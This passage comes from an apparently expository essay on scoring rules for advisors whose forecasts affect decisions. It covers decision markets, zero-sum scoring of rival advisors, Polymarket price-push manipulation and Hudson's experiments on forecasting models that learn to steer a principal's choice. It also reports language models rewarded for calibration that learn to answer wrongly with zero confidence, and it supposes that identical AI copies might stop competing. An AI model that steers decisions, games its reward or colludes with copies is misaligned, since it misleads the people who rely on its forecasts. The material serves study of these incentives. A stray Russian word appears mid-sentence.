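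A hospital can get around the theorem by scoring survival and death differently. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) credits Othman and Sandholm with a solution that uses the lopsided score Shi and colleagues used against sabotage. It counts survival as the success. An honest advisor then expects a score of 0.25 if the hospital uses treatment A and 0.01 if it uses B, so it has an incentive to favor A. The paper extends the method to more than two outcomes, provided the principal can put a number on how good each one is.

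That condition matters because the score now rewards the advisor for survival as well as accuracy, much as a consultant paid in shares of a client's project gains when the project succeeds. Hudson wants to keep the score symmetric because people find it hard to state their preferences over every possible outcome. Otherwise, a hospital would have to decide in advance, for example, how many points to give for a patient who survives with brain damage.

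Even a lopsided score can't make the advisor honest about both treatments. If the hospital is certain to use A, the advisor can give B any forecast from 0% to 50% without changing its score. Othman and Sandholm proved that no score rewards full honesty when the forecasts alone determine the decision-maker's choice.

A hospital that uses the same forecast for many similar patients has another remedy, the score that Boeken and colleagues designed to ignore predictability. Under that score, honest forecasts for A and B have the same expected penalty of zero. Two other remedies work even if the hospital sees only one outcome. One changes how the hospital chooses, and the other adds a second advisor.

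### Choosing by lottery and dividing the score

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues have the principal give every action some chance of being chosen. After seeing the result, the principal divides the ordinary score of the forecast for the chosen action by the probability it had given that action of being chosen.

Suppose the hospital uses the better-looking treatment for 90% of patients and the other for 10%, and picks the patients by lottery. The expected score then has one part for each treatment:

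| Forecasts | Part from A | Part from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (A 50%, B 10%) | 0.9 × (−0.693 ÷ 0.9) = −0.693 | 0.1 × (−0.325 ÷ 0.1) = −0.325 | −1.018 |
| A understated (A 5%, B 10%) | 0.1 × (−1.523 ÷ 0.1) = −1.523 | 0.9 × (−0.325 ÷ 0.9) = −0.325 | −1.849 |

When the advisor gets the hospital to use B nine times as often, the hospital also divides B's score by a number nine times as large, so B's contribution to the advisor's expected score stays at −0.325. The expected score is the same as if the hospital could try both treatments on the same patient and score both forecasts. The lie about A affects that score only by making the forecast for A worse, which lowers it by 0.83.

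The hospital needs both the lottery and the division. If it ran the same lottery but used the ordinary score, the lying advisor would expect a higher score (−0.445) than the honest one (−0.656).

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which questions the assistant is likely to pick, they will neglect the others. But if every question has some chance of being picked, and the assistant divides the mark for the chosen question by its chance, a student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked the whole paper.

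The same work proves that the hospital must give every treatment a positive probability if the score is to reward honesty about all of them, whichever one the hospital ends up choosing. With a single advisor, some forecasts are exceptions, but they are too rare to be useful, because a tiny change to such a forecast would again require the hospital to give every treatment a chance. The hospital can read the forecasts before setting the probabilities, as long as the advisor believes that no treatment will be ruled out.

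### What the lottery costs

With a 10% lottery, the hospital gives the worse treatment to one patient in ten and loses four lives per hundred patients. With a 1% lottery, it loses four per thousand. The hospital can make this loss as small as it likes by shrinking the lottery, but the advisor's rewards become more erratic. At 1%, the hospital multiplies the score by 100 whenever it uses B. If a patient on B survives, which the advisor thought only 10% likely, the advisor scores −230. One patient in a thousand gets B and survives. The honest advisor's average score is −1.018 with any lottery, but the standard deviation is 2.2 with a 10% lottery and 7.3 with a 1% lottery.

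A human advisor might refuse such terms. A developer can impose them when training an AI system, but each round of training provides very little information about the rare action. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data.

The bigger obstacle is that the hospital has to follow the lottery even when it picks the treatment forecast to be worse. Doctors assign patients at random in clinical trials, but normally when they don't know which treatment is better. Here an advisor with an incentive to be honest would have forecast that A saves five times as many patients, and the hospital would still have to give some patients B. Chen and colleagues discuss a manager who promises to hire the slower of two software developers some of the time, and concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". If the advisor expects the hospital to abandon the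 lottery when B comes up, it again has an incentive to understate A. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probability that they would take each action, and the division requires those probabilities.

### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations could get such forecasts from a market. In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each possible action. The organisation looks at the final forecasts, picks an action and cancels all bets on the others. Each trader earns their forecast's score minus the score of the forecast it replaced, so the organisation pays only for improvements.

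Traders in such a market prefer the action whose forecast they can improve the most. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is more likely to be profitable. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of being profitable and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees with the forecast for wind but knows that the true chance for solar is 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company will invest in wind, and the trader will earn nothing because the forecast for wind hasn't changed. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance of being profitable, the company will invest in solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 under the quadratic score for correcting the solar forecast.

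A lopsided score works for a single advisor but fails in a market. Chen and Kash repeat an example from Othman and Sandholm in which two actions succeed 80% and 75% of the time, but the market's forecasts are 80% and 30%. A trader who corrects the second forecast to 75% earns nothing, because the principal will still take the first action. A trader who raises it to 81% gets the principal to take the second action, and expects to earn about 0.20. Later traders who know the true rate have no reason to correct the 81% forecast, because the principal would then take the first action and cancel their bets, so the forecast can remain wrong and lead the principal to take the worse action.

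Choosing between actions at random can make matters worse if the score is not the right one. Chen and Kash consider a principal who takes each of two actions with a probability proportional to its forecast, and a score that makes a single advisor honest under that rule. If a market with this rule and score already has the correct forecasts of 80% and 70%, the next trader does best by changing both to 75%. The trader gains only 0.005, but the principal can no longer tell which action is better, and no later trader with the same beliefs will want to change the forecasts back.

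Dividing each payment by the probability of the chosen action fixes the market's incentives, at least for a trader who thinks about one forecast at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may still profit by misleading the others and correcting them later, as in any prediction market. The division also means that the organisation's possible losses grow without limit as it lowers the probability of the actions it doesn't prefer. Chen and colleagues suggest setting these probabilities from a budget. For each action, the organisation calculates the most it could owe before dividing by the probability, then divides that amount by the budget to get the smallest probability it can afford. It gives all the remaining probability to the action it likes best.

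Suppose a hospital opens its market at a 50% chance of survival for both treatments, and the traders leave A at 50% and lower B to 10%. If the hospital uses B and the patient dies, it owes ln 0.9 − ln 0.5 = 0.588 points, divided by the probability of using B. If a point is worth $1,000 and the budget is $60,000, the hospital must use B for at least 1% of patients. It can use A for the other 99%, because it owes nothing when the forecast hasn't moved. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes an insurance scheme that moves the risk of large payouts to a third party, but some patients would still get the worse treatment.

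The method may be easier to use in software, where a bad choice often does little harm. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) simulate agents that each hold part of the relevant information and learn from scores of this type. A contextual bandit problem is a series of choices like the hospital's, in which the decision-maker has some information about each case and sees only the result of the option it picks.

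### Two advisors scored against each other

Hudson avoids the lottery by asking two advisors instead of one. Both forecast survival under each treatment. The hospital scores their forecasts for the treatment it used, and rewards each advisor with its own score minus the other's. With more than two advisors, it subtracts the average score of the others. Either way, the rewards always add up to zero.

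Scoring an advisor relative to a rival removes its motive to influence the choice. When the hospital switches from A to B, an honest advisor's ordinary score improves from −0.693 to −0.325, but an honest rival's score improves by the same amount, so the difference between them stays at zero. An advisor can outscore its rival only by being more accurate about the treatment that the hospital uses.

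The hospital also needs a rule for when the advisors disagree. In a 2024 preprint, Hudson proposed the "optimistic-max" rule, under which the hospital believes the more hopeful forecast for each treatment and then uses the treatment that looks best. (The published version calls it "ISA-max", for "independent from suboptimal alternatives".) With the logarithmic score, the two advisors' expected rewards are:

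| Advisor 1 (A, B) | Advisor 2 (A, B) | Treatment used | Reward of advisor 1 | Reward of advisor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | B | 0 | 0 |
| 5%, 10% | 50%, 10% | A | −0.830 | 0.830 |
| 50%, 60% | 50%, 10% | B | −0.551 | 0.551 |

If both advisors understate A, the hospital uses B and each advisor earns zero. If either one instead tells the truth about A, the hospital believes the more optimistic forecast and uses A, and the honest advisor gains 0.83 at its rival's expense. If an advisor overstates B, the hospital uses B, but that advisor loses to an honest rival, so here too an advisor has a reason to tell the truth.

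The optimism matters because, if the hospital believed the gloomier forecast instead, an advisor could rule out A by claiming that it kills everyone. The hospital would never test the claim, and the other advisor could not override it with a more optimistic forecast.

Hudson proves that when all the advisors know the true probabilities, this combination is quasi-strictly proper, meaning that in every equilibrium the hospital uses the best treatment and every advisor forecasts its results honestly. Because the score is symmetric, the hospital only needs to say which set of forecasts it prefers, without assigning points to outcomes. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones of this form can be quasi-strictly proper for every set of preferences a decision maker might have, and concludes that an incentive for honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

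The guarantee for the unused treatment, B, is weak. Suppose advisor 1 wrongly reports that B saves almost nobody. Advisor 2 could punish this by forecasting slightly more than 50% for B, so that the hospital uses B and scores both forecasts. But advisor 2's own forecast would be badly wrong too, so advisor 2 gains from this only if advisor 1 has put B below about 0.1%. In equilibrium, the reported survival rate for B could be anything from 0.1% to 50%. The hospital would learn how well A works and that B is no better, which is enough to choose a treatment but not to tell a patient who refuses A what to expect from B.

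Hudson offers two ways to get honest forecasts for more of the options. In the first, the hospital picks a treatment on which the advisors disagree whenever there is one. This makes every forecast honest in theory, but the slightest error in any forecast then determines which treatment the patient gets. The second, a small lottery, is more practical. Unlike the lottery for a single advisor, it can be limited to treatments the hospital would be willing to use if it knew the truth, so no patient has to receive a terrible one.

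Some principals will not want to ignore the less hopeful forecast. Hudson shows that with two advisors they can use the average of the forecasts instead, provided they judge risky options by expected value or in a similarly consistent way. Averaging can fail with more advisors. If nineteen of twenty advisors give treatment A a 1% chance of success and treatment B a 10% chance, the last advisor can't raise the average for A above 6% or lower the average for B below 9.5%. The hospital will use B whatever the last advisor forecasts, so no advisor can gain by being the only one to tell the truth about A. The hospital can avoid this problem by picking one advisor at random and following that advisor's forecasts.

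The hospital must also describe its options in enough detail. If it asks about "surgery" without naming the surgeon, a forecast could still influence who operates. This detail can create many options, but the hospital can split them into two groups, ask which group leads to better results, and repeat the process with that group. With 1,024 treatment plans, it would reach the best one in ten rounds.

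### Training models against themselves

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks. The simulated world had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random parameters, set the true probability of each outcome. A principal with random preferences used the forecasts to choose an action, usually one that looked good according to those preferences.

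Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in the direction that improves its score. Hudson let these adjustments take account of how a forecast changed the principal's choice, so that ordinary training would teach the model to steer that choice. He compared this with two zero-sum versions. In one, the model competed against a frozen copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, he used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model and score them against each other.

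A model competing against an identical copy of itself always gets a reward of zero, but it can still learn, because training depends on how the reward would change. If the model shifts the principal from one action to another, the reward stays at zero, because the copy's forecasts are as good as the model's for both actions. If the model improves a forecast, the reward rises, because the copy is frozen and doesn't improve with it. Training therefore improves the forecasts without rewarding the model for influencing the choice.

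The models trained in the ordinary way ended up with the most accurate forecasts for the actions the principal took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and from that point the principal's results stopped improving. The steering reinforced itself because, when a forecast for an action was poor, training pushed the model to keep the principal away from that action and discouraged improvements that would have made the principal more likely to take it. With both zero-sum versions, accuracy on both measures and the principal's results kept improving. The differences from ordinary training were statistically significant.

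In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer and tried to train it out of them. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as removing the forecast's influence from the training, as expected from the argument above. The dropout version worked faster and ended with more accurate forecasts and better results for the principal, and its advantage over removing the influence was significant. Hudson guesses that when two forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate one gains if the principal takes that action, which helps the model start correcting forecasts it had been avoiding. The results changed little when Hudson used the quadratic score, averaged the forecasts, added more advisors or first trained the models on historical data.

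These experiments support the theory's account of the incentive, but they test the remedy only under favorable conditions. The principal chose actions partly at random, favoring those that looked better, so it occasionally tried even unpromising ones. A hospital that always uses the treatment that looks best would give its advisors less to learn from. The models were also far simpler than an advisor that could work out for itself how a hospital would react.

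### When one advisor knows more

Hudson's theorem assumes that the advisors have the same information. Suppose instead that both know A saves 50%, but advisor 2 sincerely believes B saves 60%, while advisor 1 knows it saves 10%. Under the optimistic rule, the hospital believes advisor 2 and uses B, even if advisor 1 honestly warns against it. Advisor 1 then earns 0.551 from its rival's mistake.

Averaging the two forecasts fails in a different way. If advisor 1 reports 10%, the average for B is 35%, the hospital uses A, and both advisors earn zero. If advisor 1 reports 41%, the average is 50.5%, the hospital uses B, and advisor 1 expects to earn 0.312. Advisor 1 therefore has a reason to soften its warning, because it earns a reward only if the hospital uses B, the treatment its rival misjudged. This is the same problem as in the solar and wind example, with the rival's forecast in place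 of the market's.

Hudson acknowledges that unequal information is still a problem for the theory, but considers it less of a concern when both advisors are part of the same model. The models still became more honest when the dropout forecasts differed, but those differences were small and random, and neither forecast came from a better-informed source. Such small errors do limited damage, because the hospital will still choose a treatment close to the best. A hospital that hires two rival firms should expect larger differences, and the scheme encourages them, because an advisor can earn money only by finding out something its rival doesn't know.

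A hospital that can put a value on outcomes can use two advisors who know different things in a simpler way. One advisor recommends a treatment and earns a reward based on how patients do. The other forecasts survival under that treatment and earns an ordinary score for accuracy. The forecaster doesn't influence the choice of treatment, so the score gives it no reason to lie.

### When the advisors cooperate

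Two advisors who care only about their rewards can't gain by conspiring, because the rewards add up to zero whatever they report. Hudson also shows that cooperation in larger groups can help the principal. In the group of twenty, several advisors acting together could raise the average for A and gain at the expense of those who had understated it.

An advisor with interests outside the score may have a reason to lie. Suppose it owns shares in the company that makes B. Acting alone, it can get B used by forecasting just over 50% for it, though it should expect to lose 0.37 points against an honest rival. It will do this if the shares are worth more to it than those points. The hospital can respond by making each point worth more money. But if the rival also owns shares and the two agree to tell the same lie, both score zero, so neither loses points by lying. Each could still gain points by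 breaking the agreement and forecasting more accurately, so the agreement depends on trust or on some way of punishing whoever breaks it.

Two copies of one AI system might not need an agreement to stop competing. The proof assumes that each advisor treats the other's forecasts as fixed when choosing its own. That was true in Hudson's experiments, where the copy was frozen during each adjustment. But a capable model that knows its rival is an identical copy, given the same question, could reason that the copy will make the same forecast it does. It would then expect zero reward from any forecast, honest or not, so even a slight preference for one treatment could decide what it tells the hospital. Using copies is the easiest way to give two advisors the same information, but it makes it harder to ensure they compete.

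## Bettors who moved the result their bets depended on

The hospital's advisor could influence which treatment patients received, but not how they fared on it. Traders in a prediction market can sometimes change the result they are betting on, and they have their own money at stake.

Since February 2026, the prediction market Polymarket has opened a new bet every five minutes, day and night, on whether the price of bitcoin will rise over the next five minutes. An "up" share pays $1 if the price ends at or above where it started, and a "down" share pays $1 if it ends lower. If "up" shares cost 30 cents, the market's forecast is a 30% chance of a rise. A trader who thinks the chance is higher expects to profit by buying, and the purchases push the forecast up, so the market rewards accuracy. But bitcoin itself trades on ordinary exchanges, where anyone with enough money can move its price for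 a few seconds.

Until August 2026, Polymarket took the opening and closing prices from single readings of Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. Trading on one exchange can still move the combined price, because other traders quickly close any price gap between exchanges. The price on the largest exchange, Binance, is usually within about 0.025% of Chainlink's. Bitcoin typically moves by only 0.066% in five minutes, so a small price change at the end can decide the bet.

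Suppose "up" shares cost 5 cents shortly before the close, and a trader buys 10,000 of them for $500. The trader then buys $1 million of bitcoin, which raises the chance of "up" to one in three, and sells it afterwards at a loss of 0.05%, or $500. The shares pay about $3,300 on average, so the trader expects to make about $2,300 before fees. Unlike the newspaper's system in the bank-run example, which gained by making events more predictable, a bettor gains most by bringing about an outcome that other traders consider unlikely, because those shares are cheap.

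### Evidence from 16,000 contracts

Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, looked for such pushes in 16,073 five-minute contracts, from the launch on 12 February to 8 April 2026. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so they could calculate the profit of each of the 243,155 wallets (anonymous accounts) that traded. They compared these records with trading on Binance.

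After Polymarket began offering these bets, the gap between purchases and sales of bitcoin on Binance in the last ten seconds of each contract grew by about 50% relative to the rest of the five minutes. The increase was about four times as large in contracts that were still close to even ten seconds before the end. A price change caused by real news normally lasts, but in those contracts about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others.

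To find the contracts most likely to involve manipulation, Dai and colleagues divided the net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds by its typical size earlier in the same contract. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, as manipulated. This measure does not depend on who won the bet or what the shares cost. The cutoff is a convention, and the group probably includes some contracts where the large trades were ordinary.

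In about half of these contracts, the late trading went against the side that the market favoured. The underdog then won far more often than usual:

| Market's confidence in the favourite, ten seconds before the close | Underdog wins after a push in its favour | Underdog wins in normal contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 65% | 41% |
| 60–70% | 68% | 29% |
| 70–80% | 54% | 18% |
| 80–90% | 54% | 9% |
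| 90–100% | 34% | 1% |

The table alone does not prove manipulation. Any large late purchase raises the price, whatever the buyer's motive, and the last column includes contracts in which nobody traded heavily against the favourite. The reversals and the concentration in close contests are better evidence of intent.

Dai and colleagues also consider an innocent explanation. Market makers, who offer to both buy and sell shares, might be trading bitcoin to protect themselves against losses on Polymarket. But when one side is almost certain to win, a small change in bitcoin's price barely affects the value of the shares, so market makers have little risk to protect against. Their exposure also builds up over the five minutes, whereas the bitcoin trades came in a burst at the end.

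### Who gained and who lost

Dai and colleagues call a wallet a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the labelled contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. The profits and losses were:

| Group | Wallets | Labelled contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

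By definition, the first group made money in the labelled contracts. Traders who were just lucky in those contracts would also show a large profit there and no unusual profit elsewhere, so some of the $8.2 million may be due to luck. The researchers could not see who placed the trades on Binance, and they did not subtract Polymarket's fees or the cost of moving bitcoin's price. Ordinary traders' losses are easier to interpret. They were about $4,700 per labelled contract, compared with about $220 in the others.

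Dai and colleagues review earlier research on prediction markets, which mostly found that manipulators did little lasting harm. Those manipulators tried to move the forecast away from the truth, so better-informed traders could profit by correcting it. This defence fails when a manipulator changes the outcome itself, because traders who bet on the original forecast lose their money.

### Longer contracts and averaged prices

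Polymarket has offered a fifteen-minute version of the bet since October 2025, using the same Chainlink prices. Manipulation was largely absent from that version. Before the five-minute version launched, net trading on Binance in the last ten seconds of the fifteen-minute contracts rose by only about 7%. Dai and colleagues detected neither larger price movements nor a reversal afterwards.

They explain this with a model in which a push pays only if the price is already close to its starting level. Over a longer period, the price has more time to move away, so a push of a given size decides the bet less often. This is probably only part of the explanation. If bitcoin's price follows a random walk, a typical fifteen-minute change is about 1.7 times as large as a five-minute one, which makes close finishes about 40% rarer. That seems too small to explain the drop in extra trading from 50% to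 7%. Traders may also have needed time to discover the method.

Polymarket's rule change in August 2026 provides a clearer test. It replaced single price readings with averages, and from 14 August the five-minute contracts used the average price over 60 seconds. Pushing the price in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the switch with 79 days under the 60-second rule. Before the switch, pushes against favourites at 90% or more succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% in normal contracts. Afterwards the rates were 2.5% and 2.0%. The later figures use the market's confidence 60 seconds before the close, when the averaging begins. The 921 wallets that met the definition of a manipulator before the switch made $7.4 million on labelled contracts before it and $8,000 afterwards. Some fall was likely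 anyway, because Dai and colleagues chose these wallets for their past profits. The researchers found little evidence that manipulators adapted by spreading their trades over the whole minute.

### A temperature sensor in Paris

Polymarket also takes bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. In April 2026 it settled them with readings from an automatic weather station that the national forecaster, Météo-France, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. The readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the day's high, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

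Particle News reported that the bets paid out roughly $34,000 to $37,000. Bubblemaps, a company that analyses blockchain records, identified a wallet that spent about $120 on unlikely outcomes minutes before the second jump and ended up with about $21,000. Nearby weather stations recorded no similar rise.

Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport's gendarmerie, alleging that someone had tampered with an automated data system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data, but did not name a suspect or a method. Travel Extra's headline, *Meteo-France says hairdryer was used to alter temperature readings at Paris CDG*, goes further than that statement. Newswav described the hairdryer claims as unverified.

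The jumps and the payouts are documented, but the tampering is an allegation. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported on 23 April 2026 that police were investigating, but that the authorities had not identified a suspect or confirmed how anyone might have altered the readings. *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026) reported that France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket in July, but that order is not a finding about the sensor.

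If someone did heat the sensor, they changed the measurement but not the weather. Airport staff, who had no part in the bets and need accurate readings to operate safely, would also have received false ones. Settling the bets on readings from several stations would make this kind of tampering harder, as averaging did for bitcoin.

### Advice that influences its own grade

An advisor may not need to tamper with an exchange or a thermometer if its report can sway the person or system that grades its advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) analyses advisors, including language models, that submit written recommendations. After the decision, the principal pays each advisor according to a label, the recorded verdict on its advice, which might come from a test, an audit or another language model.

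Della Penna's aim is to let a report influence the decision while keeping it away from the label. The analysis compares the actual label with a reference label, which the principal produces without using the advisor's own report, except through the decision it led to. Honesty is the advisor's best choice whenever

m > D + 2Lε.

The symbols mean:

- m is the margin for honesty, the smallest amount of expected pay that an advisor would lose by misreporting if the principal used the reference label.
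- D is the most the advisor could gain outside its pay by misreporting to change the decision.
- L is the gap between the highest and lowest payments that different labels could produce.
- ε is the leakage, the most by which the probability of any verdict can differ between the actual label and the reference label.

Suppose a client must choose between suppliers A and B. The advisor gets $1,000 if a reference reviewer later agrees with its recommendation and nothing otherwise, so L is $1,000. The advisor believes B is better and expects a 65% chance that the reviewer will agree. Recommending B therefore earns $650 on average and recommending A earns $350, so m is $300. Supplier A offers the advisor a $100 commission, so D is $100. If ε is 0.05, 2Lε is also $100. The advisor recommends B because m is greater than the $200 total of D and 2Lε.

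The leakage counts twice because it can both lower the reward for honesty and raise the reward for lying. If the actual reviewer leans five points towards A whatever the report says, recommending B earns $600 and recommending A earns $400, so the margin shrinks by $100. If the reviewer has no such bias but a report in favour of A can move it five points towards A, the margin shrinks by only $50. Della Penna's ε covers both the reviewer's bias and the report's influence, and a constructed example proves that the factor of two cannot be lowered in general. The condition is sufficient for honesty, but an advisor may still be honest when it fails.

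### Why paying more helps with only one of the problems

Suppose the commission is $250 and the leakage is still 0.05. The margin of $300 is less than $250 + $100, so the advisor would rather recommend A if the reviewer leans toward A. Doubling the payment for agreement fixes this. The margin rises to $600, which is more than $250 + $200, because the commission stays the same. For the same reason, the mayor in Boutilier's example could make lying less tempting by scaling up the forecaster's score.

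Larger payments don't help if the advisor can gain too much from the reviewer. Suppose there is no commission, but the reviewer leans 20 points towards A. Recommending B then earns $450 and recommending A earns $550, so lying pays $100 more. If the client pays ten times as much, lying pays $1,000 more. Multiplying all payments by c satisfies Della Penna's condition only if

c(m − 2Lε) > D,

which is impossible unless m is greater than 2Lε. In this example, the leakage must be below 0.15. Even then, larger payments help only if the advisor's outside interest does not grow with them. A vendor whose contract grows with the client's budget may have more to gain from a bad decision when the client can afford to pay more for advice.

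Larger payments create a problem on Polymarket similar to Della Penna's leakage, although that leakage comes from reports and biased evaluators, while Polymarket's traders acted directly on bitcoin's price. Moving the price costs the same however much a trader has bet, so a bigger bet makes moving it more profitable. Polymarket reduced the manipulation by weakening the effect of moving the price, and it still pays $1 for a winning share.

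A principal can also reduce leakage by using the reference label for a random selection of decisions. If the commission is $150 and the leakage is 0.1, the client needs a margin above $350 to make honesty the advisor's best choice, but has only $300. Using the reference reviewer in more than a quarter of cases reduces the effective leakage enough for the $300 margin to work. The advisor must not be able to influence which cases are selected.

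Della Penna shows that paying many advisors according to whether the decision they advised on turned out well can leave each with very little reason to be honest. In a simplified version of the example, 21 advisors each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, and the principal follows the majority. One advisor's report changes the decision only if the other twenty split evenly, which happens about 3% of the time, so lying lowers that advisor's expected payment by at most about 3% of the range of payments. If the principal instead pays each advisor for agreeing with the majority of the others, lying lowers the expected payment by about 37% of the range, and no advisor can influence the majority it is scored against. But advisors who collude can defeat this scheme, as can one person who controls several of them.

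An evaluator that never sees the reports can still be wrong, and two separate prompts to the same language model may share biases. Della Penna points out that experiments can reveal leakage but cannot show that it is below a given limit when there are many possible labels. The principal has to build that limit into the system, for example by adding random noise to the evaluation, though the noise also reduces the margin for honesty.

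### From bettors to AI advisors

Polymarket's traders knew how they would be paid, chose to take part and kept their winnings. An AI system trained to forecast accurately receives no money. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, and a system that could not change outcomes during training may not learn to try. The betting data cannot show whether such a system would learn to do so.

We also can't tell from these bettors how common such behaviour would be among AI advisors. Only 0.34% of the wallets met the definition of a manipulator, but a market attracts people who are looking for weaknesses in its rules, and one person may own several wallets. With AI, the proportion could be close to zero or close to 100%, because copies of one model are likely to share the habits they learned in training. Risks that deter many people, such as losing money or going to prison, might not deter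 an AI system.

Any trader with enough money could exploit a payment rule based on a single price reading, whether a person or a program placed the orders. Polymarket greatly reduced the problem without knowing who the manipulators were.

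## Language models trained on the accuracy of their forecasts

To train a language model as a forecaster, a developer gives it a question, such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire before 1 March, and news articles from before a cutoff date. The model answers each question several times, each time writing out its reasoning and ending with a probability, which usually differs between attempts. Once the answer is known, a program scores every attempt with a proper scoring rule and adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts that scored better than average for that question become more likely and the others less likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of from examples to copy.

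The usual reward is −(p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is the negative of the Brier score, and it ranks forecasts in the same order as the quadratic score. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an early use of this reward, on a model with 14 billion parameters.

Suppose a model forecasts the same event four times, giving 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.64, −0.36, −0.16 and −0.04, and training strengthens the 80% forecast most. A single question always pushes the model towards 0% or 100%, so it learns the true frequency only over many questions. If similar events happen 70% of the time, forecasts of 60% and 80% earn the same average reward, and the model's forecasts settle near 70%.

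Small details of the training can upset this balance. The standard version of the method divides each group's rewards by their spread. Suppose two attempts give 5% and 15% for a type of event that happens 10% of the time. The 15% forecast scores better by 0.18 when the event happens, and the 5% forecast scores better by 0.02 when it doesn't. The второй outcome is nine times as common, so the two effects balance. After the division, both gaps are the same size, so the more common outcome has more influence and the forecasts drift towards 0%. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, left out the division to preserve the scoring rule's incentives.

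### Why rewarding right answers leaves a model overconfident

Most reasoning models learn from a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.3 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. The reward doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is, so a model that always claims to be certain isn't penalized.

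Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed adding a quadratic penalty. If the model states a confidence q, it earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. This is the lopsided score that Shi and colleagues designed to discourage sabotage, with a right answer counted as success. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating p, the true chance that this answer is right.

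To test it, Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error measures the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that were right:

| Training | Right answers, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other question sets |
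|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With the quadratic penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The untrained model was already overconfident. The right-or-wrong reward improved its accuracy but did not correct its overconfidence. Its calibration error after this training was 0.37, which is what a model that is right 63% of the time would get by claiming certainty on every question. On unfamiliar questions, the training made calibration worse. The quadratic penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

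### Wrong answers that are easy to predict

The quadratic penalty doesn't work without the reward for being right, because on its own it gives a perfect score to a model that answers wrongly on purpose and states a confidence of 0%. The model controls whether its answer is right, like the forecaster who sabotages a product launch and then predicts failure.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models do learn this. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters under many different rewards. On their own version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs, the shares of right answers were:

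| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Quadratic penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right-or-wrong plus quadratic penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right-or-wrong plus doubled quadratic penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right-or-wrong plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

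The last two rows show that even a reward for right answers may be too weak. With the doubled penalty, an honest model's expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, its chance of being right, is below 50%. It would do better on such questions to give a wrong answer with no confidence, for a reward of zero. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. The accuracy losses fit this account, since they were proportionally largest on the hard questions. The doubled penalty did little harm on one set of mathematics problems but eliminated nearly all right answers on another. Damani and colleagues had tried similar rewards without finding clear evidence of the problem.

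By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, although it could have answered most of the easy questions. Such replies look modest, and their calibration would be excellent. This is a simple kind of steering that affected only the model's own answers. It required no plan, because training strengthened whichever failed attempts came with low confidence.

### One model and five scoring rules

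A model that forecasts news events has no control over them, so it can be rewarded for accuracy alone. Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about events between July 2024 and January 2026. They changed only the scoring rule between versions and tested each one on 965 other questions.

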